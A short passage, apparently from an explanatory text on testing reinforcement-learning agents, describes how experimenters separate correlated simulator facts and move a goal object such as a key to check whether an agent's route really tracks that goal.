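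As in the earlier examples, the experimenter has to change facts together if they can substitute for each other, and separate facts that usually occur together. For example, if the guard always carries a red lamp, a replay can send the lamp into one room and the guard into the other.

Claims about goals need a different kind of replay, because "the agent is heading for the key" doesn't correspond to a single simulator variable. The experimenter can start the episode with the key somewhere else and check whether the agent's route follows it, as in the test that moved CoinRun's coin.
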